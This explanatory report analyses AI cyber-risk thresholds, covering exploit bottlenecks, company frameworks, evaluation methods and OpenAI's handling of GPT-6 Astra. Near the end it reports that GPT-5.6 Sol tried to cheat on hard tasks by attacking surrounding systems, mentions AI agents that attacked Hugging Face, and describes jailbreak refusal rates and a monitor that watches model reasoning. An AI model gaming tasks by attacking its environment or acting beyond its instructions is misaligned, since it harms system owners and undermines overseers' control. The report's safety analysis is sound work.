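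Whether four months is enough depends partly on how fast people install patches. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of users of widely used software install a patch within two weeks to three months. If installation takes three months, defenders would have only one month to find the flaws and write the patches. The policy also does nothing about flaws that attackers find after the unrestricted model comes out.

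Halstead and Righetti expect the risk to rise most in the first few months after the AI tools appear. Defenders should start to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as new software, checked with AI by its makers, replaces older products.

### Testing the bottleneck claim

The authors and both groups of respondents agree that writing an elite exploit is harder than the rest of the work. But the rest of the work may also stop some attackers. The experts' median estimate was a 0% chance, after rounding, that an OC2 hacker who already had an exploit could do the rest. If they are right, giving these hackers elite exploits would add almost nothing to the risk they pose.

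The experts still expected the chance of a $10 billion worm to more than triple. Some noted that a model able to help OC2 hackers would probably help more skilled groups too. Halstead and Righetti add that a model good enough to write elite exploits would probably be good at the rest of the programming. In that case, passing the exploit test would be a sign of broader ability, and much of the extra risk would come from the model's other abilities. The two expert answers also come from different waves, so they may partly reflect different people.

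Attackers might also manage without an elite exploit. Halstead and Righetti list three ways their reviewers suggested, but leave them out of the model.

A worm could combine several weaker exploits for less common software. Each would be easier to find than an elite exploit, but the attacker would need more of them and would have to make them work together. AI might make this practical before it could produce a single elite exploit. If so, a developer that tested only for elite exploits would recognize the risk too late.

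A worm could also rely on its victims to help it spread. Most of the 17 worms in the dataset spread by email. ILOVEYOU reached about 50 million computers, roughly 75 times as many as NotPetya, because people opened an attachment. Email filters have since made this much harder. But in the Lloyd's scenarios, which Halstead and Righetti use to set the top of their damage range, the worm also arrives in an email that an employee has to open. Their upper figure therefore comes from an attack that does not meet their own definition of an elite exploit. NotPetya did use elite exploits, but it also used stolen passwords to reach computers that had the patch.

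The third possibility is a worm that changes its methods as it spreads. In June 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* described a working prototype that uses AI to devise its attacks as it goes. Its creators at the University of Toronto withheld some details to avoid helping criminals. According to OODA Loop's *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares*, patching a single flaw would not stop the worm, because it looks for different flaws on different machines.

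According to Scientific American, the researchers built the prototype in an isolated virtual environment, so it shows that such a worm is possible but not how far one would spread in networks that security teams were defending. It still weakens the bottleneck claim more than the other two alternatives do, because a worm that can find a new way into each machine has less need for one exploit that works on 10 million of them.

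Elite exploits are thus the main obstacle to a worm like WannaCry, but perhaps not to every worm that could do as much damage.

### What Claude Mythos changes

In the first wave of the survey, the median expert expected AI to meet the uplift condition in 2031 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029, though another part of the report gives 2032 and 2030. Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026, less than a year after that first wave.

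The company had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws. In another test, Mythos wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch.

None of the exploits that Anthropic reported had all four elite features. The closest gave remote control of a computer at the highest level of privilege without any user action, but it worked against FreeBSD, an operating system that runs on only a small fraction of servers. The results also come from Anthropic's own expert teams, which had very large computing budgets. The uplift condition concerns what a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could do in three months, so showing whether a model meets it would require a study of such hackers.

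Access also matters. Anthropic at first limited Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations, and had not publicly released a version without strong cyber safeguards when Halstead and Righetti finished their report. They therefore concluded that AI had not met their condition. But they could not rule out that a model as capable as Mythos would meet it if anyone could download the model without safeguards. They now consider the forecasts of 2029 and 2031 conservative.

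## How the factors set priorities for AI capabilities

A developer could test a model for hundreds of abilities, and it has to decide which ones justify expensive tests and strict safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum expects the risk factors to guide that decision. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. *Combination.* Severe harm requires several factors at once: a willing actor, a target whose failure would hurt many people, a technique that works there and usually a vulnerability.
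2. *Scarcity.* One or two of these factors are much harder to obtain than the rest.
3. *Supply.* An AI model could give a scarce factor to many actors who lack it, and some of them would use it.
4. *Lag.* Defenders would not adapt fast enough to cancel the effect.
5. *Priority.* A capability that supplies a scarce factor therefore deserves more attention than one that supplies a common factor.

Anyone who accepts the four premises should probably accept the conclusion. But all four are disputable, and a developer's answers to the objections affect which capabilities rank highest.

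### Harm from many small attacks

The combination of factors describes a single disastrous attack, but many small attacks can also add up to a large loss. If fraudsters take $10,000 from each of 100,000 people, the total is a billion dollars, and none of the frauds needs a remarkable target, technique or vulnerability.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, lists large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through scaled fraud, extortion and scams as one of its three catastrophic cyber outcomes. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how a threshold should treat uplift that might help many novices who together overwhelm defenders, compared with uplift that might help one actor carry out one enormous attack.

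The argument can still hold despite this objection if the analyst looks at whole campaigns, because mass fraud has scarce inputs too. Meta lists two abilities that would enable it: moving stolen money through chains of accounts while evading money-laundering controls, and running tens of thousands of realistic accounts with little human help. People do much of this work now, and their time limits the number of victims. The ranking of capabilities does change, however, because running thousands of mediocre scams at once may matter more than writing a brilliant exploit.

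Whether accumulated losses count as severe depends partly on the definition. California's law counts only single incidents. Meta's fraud outcome fits awkwardly with its criteria, which cover harms that people feel immediately or cannot remedy. Other processes in the company handle harms that unfold gradually. Meta may consider laundered money unrecoverable, which would make fraud a harm that people cannot remedy.

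Small attacks can also make one another worse, so adding up the damage each would do alone can underestimate the total. A hospital that loses its records can send patients to nearby hospitals, but if two hundred hospitals lose their records in the same week, they may have nowhere to send patients.

### Mistaking the bottleneck

Whether a capability is scarce is an empirical question, and researchers may have got the answer wrong for phishing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that many studies have tested how well language models write phishing emails. If writing emails had been the main obstacle, phishing should have surged after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, saw attacks rise gradually until March 2023 and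 then drop suddenly, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away domain names.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda of Cisco infer that email writing was probably not the bottleneck. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible emails so that only the most susceptible people reply. If he is right, tests of fluent writing measured the wrong skill.

However, the number of attacks doesn't show how many succeed. Better emails could have increased losses without increasing the count, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that slow adoption is another possible explanation. Their evidence best supports the narrower claim that a shortage of well-written emails did not limit the number of attacks.

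Sudden changes in the supply of one factor can help show whether it is a real bottleneck. Freenom's closure cut the supply of one factor, and the Shadow Brokers leak increased the supply of powerful exploits. Such changes are better evidence than opinion, but they are rare. The Frontier Model Forum recommends "bottleneck assessments", which test for capabilities that experts believe would remove an obstacle to severe harm. If the experts are wrong, the assessment may test for the wrong capability. Even elite exploits, the best-supported bottleneck so far, may have substitutes.

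A developer can guard against misjudging which steps of an attack are hardest by testing models on whole attacks as well as on those steps. If a model completes a whole attack, it does not matter much where experts expected it to fail.

### From capability to actual use

A model might be able to supply a scarce factor without attackers ever using it for that purpose. This is the main criticism made by Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who argue that researchers often present success on a benchmark as direct evidence of risk. A conventional risk assessment identifies a hazard and estimates its frequency and consequences. A benchmark identifies the hazard and informs part of the frequency estimate by testing whether the model can do the task, but it does not measure whether attackers would want to use the model or how much damage they would do.

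To estimate adoption, Lukošiūtė and Swanda ask whether the AI tool makes an operation cheaper, lets attackers hit many more victims, requires little expertise and helps attackers evade defences. To estimate impact, they ask who would adopt the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it increases the number of attackers.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda assessed the risk from AI assistants that answer attackers' technical questions. They wrote 100 requests for help with small tasks that attackers commonly perform, worded so that the malicious purpose was not obvious. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 90% to 99% of the requests and answered 33% to 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be only moderate because the assistants saved some time but did not allow attacks on a much larger scale or enable a complete novice to carry one out.

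Lukošiūtė and Swanda also offer a warning from the history of machine learning. Researchers spent a decade studying adversarial examples, images with small, calculated changes that make a classifier misidentify them, and published thousands of papers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of criminals using these images to cause harm in a working system. People who wanted to fool a camera used cruder methods, such as wearing a mask.

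#### What happened after February 2025

Attackers have adopted AI much more widely since Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote. Examples include the GTG-1002 espionage, the six-hour credential-stealing campaign and exploit_agent. Lukošiūtė and Swanda anticipated some of this. They said a likely next concern was that ransomware gangs would automate their work after a break-in, because this would save labour and let them attack more victims.

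Their framework has held up better than their assessment of the models of the time. Under it, the 2026 tools would be far more worrying because they score well on cost and scale. It would also explain why these cases are not known to have caused severe harm, since the attackers mostly wanted data, passwords or access to ordinary websites.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider the objection that nobody can predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so researchers should test broadly and treat the results as an early warning. They answer that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. That is fair, but the case for broad testing has become stronger since Claude Mythos. Models went from poor to very good at writing exploits within months, and tests revealed this before incident data could have. When attacks are rare and very damaging, a developer that waits for proof that attackers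 have adopted a capability may not get it until a disaster has happened.

### What defenders gain from the same capability

Defenders may lag behind attackers even if they get a model first, because early access doesn't speed up the installation of patches and may not reach the organisations that need it most. The Frontier Model Forum notes that small organisations may lack the staff to pass strict vetting, and that applicants can fake credentials. Optimists reject the premise that defenders will lag, since defenders can use the same model and may get it before attackers do.

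Still, the objection shows that Priority is too simple as it stands. A developer should consider how much a capability helps defenders as well as how much it helps attackers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's skill at finding flaws would add $500 million a year to the damage attackers do but help defenders prevent $400 million of it. Its skill at hiding malware from detection tools would add $200 million and benefit defenders by $20 million. The net increase is $100 million for finding flaws and $180 million for hiding malware, so hiding malware should come first, even though it helps attackers less.

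The real figures are unknown and depend on who gets access, but some capabilities clearly have fewer legitimate users than others. Almost every software maker can use a tool that finds flaws, while few people other than attackers and professional testers need malware that avoids detection.

### What the companies' thresholds name

Companies apply these judgements when they set thresholds, which list the factors they think would turn a capable model into a dangerous one. The table takes its wording for Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI's High level from the Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 list. The Meta rows use the version Meta announced on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), and the entry for OpenAI's Critical level follows the company's September wording.

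| Threshold | Actor | Target | Technique | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled, for instance with undergraduate-level knowledge | Not named | Automated development and exploitation | New, high-value flaws |
| Anthropic | Not named | Not named | Destructive attacks, complex malware, intrusions that are hard to detect | Chains of new zero-day exploits |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Not named | Not named | "High impact cyber attacks" | Not named |
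| Meta, Cyber 1 | Not named | Environments with security typical of their kind | A chain of techniques, from break-in to theft or ransom | Not named |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Not named | Popular current software | Automated discovery and exploitation | Critical zero-days that take expert teams a month or more to find |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Not named | Individuals and organisations | Fraud, extortion and scams at scale | Not named |
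| Microsoft, High | Low to medium skill | Includes critical infrastructure | Complex malware and highly disruptive attacks | New zero-day exploit chains |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low-skilled, or expert and well-resourced | Hardened targets, for the experts | Novel, effective strategies, for the experts | Major flaws, for the low-skilled |
| OpenAI, High | Not named | Reasonably hardened targets | Automated end-to-end operations | Operationally relevant flaws |
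| OpenAI, Critical | No human needed beyond setting a goal | Many hardened critical systems | Novel end-to-end strategies | Zero-day exploits of all severity levels |

Anthropic's row may be out of date. The company substantially rewrote its policy on 24 February, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

Google DeepMind's threshold includes almost no factors. A model crosses it by giving enough uplift to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. This criterion is closest to what a developer ultimately cares about, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether a model meets it. Amazon's wording is easier to test because it describes the attacker's education and the task.

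Every other company names new or serious vulnerabilities, usually zero-days. This focus makes sense for well-defended targets, but WannaCry and NotPetya used a flaw that Microsoft had already patched, so a model that turned patches into exploits could be very dangerous without discovering any vulnerabilities. The vulnerability part of OpenAI's High level refers more broadly to "operationally relevant" flaws, but still requires the model to discover them as well as exploit them.

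#### Hardened targets and important ones

Several capability thresholds cover only attacks on hardened targets. This criterion takes account of a target's defences, but not how many people depend on it or how quickly it can recover. Change Healthcare was poorly protected, and the attack on it cost billions. A model that could break into only poorly protected organisations might therefore cause severe harm without crossing these thresholds.

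Developers can reasonably defend their wording by arguing that attackers can already break into weak targets, so AI helps most against the targets they currently fail to breach. This argument works if better-defended targets are protected by attackers' lack of skill, but it works less well if weak targets have survived because skilled attackers lacked the time to attack them.

Meta's revision addresses part of this problem. Its earlier Cyber 1 threshold required the model to compromise a corporate environment with best-practice protection, "fully patched" and with multi-factor authentication. The target now needs only the security typical of its kind of environment, but the attack must also cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. A waterworks with typical security for its sector would now be in scope if enough people depended on it.

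The revision also removes a direct test of whether defenders could keep up. The old Cyber 2 threshold covered zero-days that a model could exploit "before defenders can find and patch them". The new version instead compares the model with human experts on time and cost, which is easier to measure.

### Five capabilities and how to test them

The Frontier Model Forum lists five capabilities that may indicate a model has reached a threshold. In each case, the question is whether the model performs the task significantly better than other resources an attacker could use. The Forum does not match the capabilities to risk factors, but they correspond fairly well:

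| Capability | Factor it mainly changes | Most useful kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to plan an attack, for instance by gathering information on targets | Target, and the skill the actor needs | Uplift trial |
| Discovering a new zero-day exploit | Vulnerability | Capture-the-flag tasks, then real software |
| Developing complex malware | Technique | Capture-the-flag tasks, then a cyber range with detection tools |
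| Gaining higher privileges, for instance while moving through a network | Technique | Cyber range |
| Attacking a hardened target autonomously | Actor, target and technique together | Cyber range with active defenders |

#### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, the model attacks a small, isolated system where the testers have hidden a piece of text called the flag. The attack succeeds if the model retrieves the flag. These tasks are quick to run and easy to score, so testers can use many of them and see which skills a model has.

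A success shows the model can do the task when told what to look for, but real attackers have to work out for themselves what is worth attempting. The model may also have seen a published solution in its training data. AISI warns that even its expert-level tasks test specific skills in isolation, whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps across several machines. Easy tasks stop being informative once every new model solves them. OpenAI has retired its internal capture-the-flag set and the public benchmark CVE-Bench for this reason.

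A failure is also hard to interpret, because developers give their models different tools and prompts, and a model that fails with one set may succeed with another.

#### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network where a model must work out for itself how to move from one machine to the next. A test on a range can show whether the model keeps track of stolen passwords, abandons dead ends and combines steps it can already perform separately. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* proposes scenario-based tests because isolated tasks don't capture how uncertain a real campaign is or how each step depends on earlier ones.

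For the autonomous-attack indicator, the range needs active defenders, which AISI's range lacked. A range also can't show how much real-world harm an attack would cause unless its designers reproduce what people depend on, which is harder than reproducing the computers.

#### Uplift trials

An uplift trial gives one group of people the AI model and another group ordinary resources, such as a search engine, and compares how well they do. Only this kind of test directly measures what AI adds to a human attacker. It is particularly useful for planning, where much of the information is public and the model may save an attacker only some reading.

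Such trials need many participants. Suppose six of 20 novices succeed with the model and two of 20 succeed without it. The success rate has tripled, but if the model made no difference and the same eight people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about 12% of the time. The participants are also volunteers rather than criminals, and a better model may appear before the trial ends.

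Uplift studies are rare. The Frontier Model Forum's incomplete list of public cyber evaluations has more than 40 entries, and only two, both from Meta, included one. Many thresholds concern how much AI would help people with limited skill, but the public evidence comes mostly from tests of models working alone.

#### What the five indicators leave out

None of the five capabilities covers process knowledge, such as knowing which settings would destroy a refrigeration plant. A developer that used only these indicators could learn that its model was excellent at reaching industrial controllers, but not whether the model could provide instructions for what to do next. The list also omits social engineering, though the Forum includes it among the skills evaluators currently test. This omission matters because voice phishing is now a common way into company networks.

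### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra is the most detailed public example of a developer applying such a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for the model. It had placed earlier models no higher than High. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems in real use without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

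The condition about exploits specifies the vulnerability and the target, and the condition about whole attacks specifies the technique and the target. Both account for the actor by specifying that no skilled human is needed. Neither covers how many people would have access to the model or how much damage they could do with it.

#### The evidence

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, where models write exploits for known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. OpenAI doubts this result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different old flaw it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark with 20 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days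 in the process.

OpenAI's security experts then tested Astra on two real products, a browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas or technical guidance. Astra had a working chain of exploits for the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra adapted the chain to the public release in another 12 hours. For the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to find new flaws and write an exploit that gave an ordinary user administrator privileges.

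The lack of expert guidance makes these results much stronger evidence of autonomy than Forescout's test on an industrial controller. But neither exploit was elite by Halstead and Righetti's definition, because the browser chain worked only when the browser opened a particular file, and the operating-system exploit required access to the machine.

Irregular, which tested Astra independently, reported a more mixed picture:

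| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| The seven hardest "Elite" challenges in that set | 0 | 0 |
| Long attack scenarios solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Astra found a flaw that let anyone read and change data in a widely used cloud database without logging in. Its average success rate was 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation tasks, but only 52% on tasks about evading detection. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

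That last finding seems to conflict with a threshold that mentions hardened targets in both conditions. OpenAI and Irregular may have used "hardened" differently, since the industry has no agreed definition. OpenAI's explanation of its decision closely follows the condition about exploits. The public evidence for that condition is strong on autonomy but more limited on "many" critical systems.

The decision still looks reasonable. As OpenAI points out, its evaluations set a lower bound on Astra's capabilities, because better tools or longer attempts might reveal more. If the company was wrong to call Astra Critical, it delayed a product and inconvenienced some customers, which is far less harm than the opposite mistake could have caused.

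#### The scenarios behind the safeguards

The system card gives some of the detail missing from the threshold. OpenAI considers three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit for a widely used system that could power a worm, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. For each, it asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs.

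Threat models can also cover harm that a model causes without a malicious user. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack, along with the early evidence about Astra, as a reason for stronger safeguards. When the model itself is the actor, vetting customers would not be enough.

#### The safeguards that followed

OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and delayed larger training runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August. It encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated its training systems more strictly and monitored every internal use of Astra in which it could operate tools.

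For release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests with jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation suggests why refusals are only one layer of protection. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to check conversations and block dangerous answers, and it applies a stricter version of the model's rules to accounts it considers risky.

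Another monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, and can stop the task. It runs while the model is working, so harm may occur before it intervenes. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

To see whether Astra would behave like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI gave it very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later cautioned that finding no failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

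Advanced security work was initially open only to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The programme changes what Astra will do:

| Task | Astra's normal completion rate | With Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits to demonstrate a flaw | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Under Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed all the tasks on finding, analysing and patching flaws. A developer can therefore give defenders a much more useful model than the public gets. But a stolen Daybreak Blue account would be valuable to an attacker, and OpenAI includes such compromised accounts in its threat model.

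Most of these measures limit who can use the capability, and reporting the new flaws to software makers reduces the number of vulnerabilities. They make a hospital or power company less vulnerable to the next model only if defenders use the time and tools they gain.

### Attackers who are already skilled

Some company frameworks cover highly skilled attackers. Microsoft's Critical level includes expert actors, Meta considers state and non-state attackers of different skill levels, and OpenAI's assessment of Astra covered well-resourced operations. But most thresholds in the table either refer to less skilled attackers or don't specify an actor.

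The usual argument for this focus is that states already have the scarce factors. A model that can write elite exploits would greatly expand what a lone hacker can do, but would add little to a state agency that already employs people who can write them. The Frontier Model Forum adds that state groups may pay more attention to international norms.

This argument is only about whether a group can attack, but how often it can attack also matters. Suppose a state employs twelve specialists who each need six months to write an exploit. They produce 24 a year. If AI cuts the work to one month, they produce 144. Their best exploit may be no better than before, but they can attack more targets and have less reason to save exploits for espionage. A small proportional gain can also matter when a group already has a realistic chance of causing severe harm. In Halstead and Righetti's model of worms,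 almost all of the existing risk came from states.

Current tests would mostly miss this kind of uplift. A trial with novices doesn't measure it, and OpenAI's experts gave Astra no help because they wanted to know what it could do alone. According to the system card, people doing AI-assisted vulnerability research usually work with the model, suggesting ideas and steering it away from dead ends. A state team would work that way too, so Astra's results probably understate what the team could achieve with it. A better test would give experienced researchers the same hard targets with and without the model and record how long they took.

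Safeguards may also work less well against these attackers. A patient group can divide a harmful project into innocent-looking requests, take over a trusted account or try to steal the model. It can also use an open-weight model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that these models have guardrails that are easier to remove, and that developers have more trouble seeing how they are used. A state with its own capable model doesn't need access to anyone else's. For such attackers, a developer's test results may be more useful as a warning to defenders than as a reason to restrict customers.
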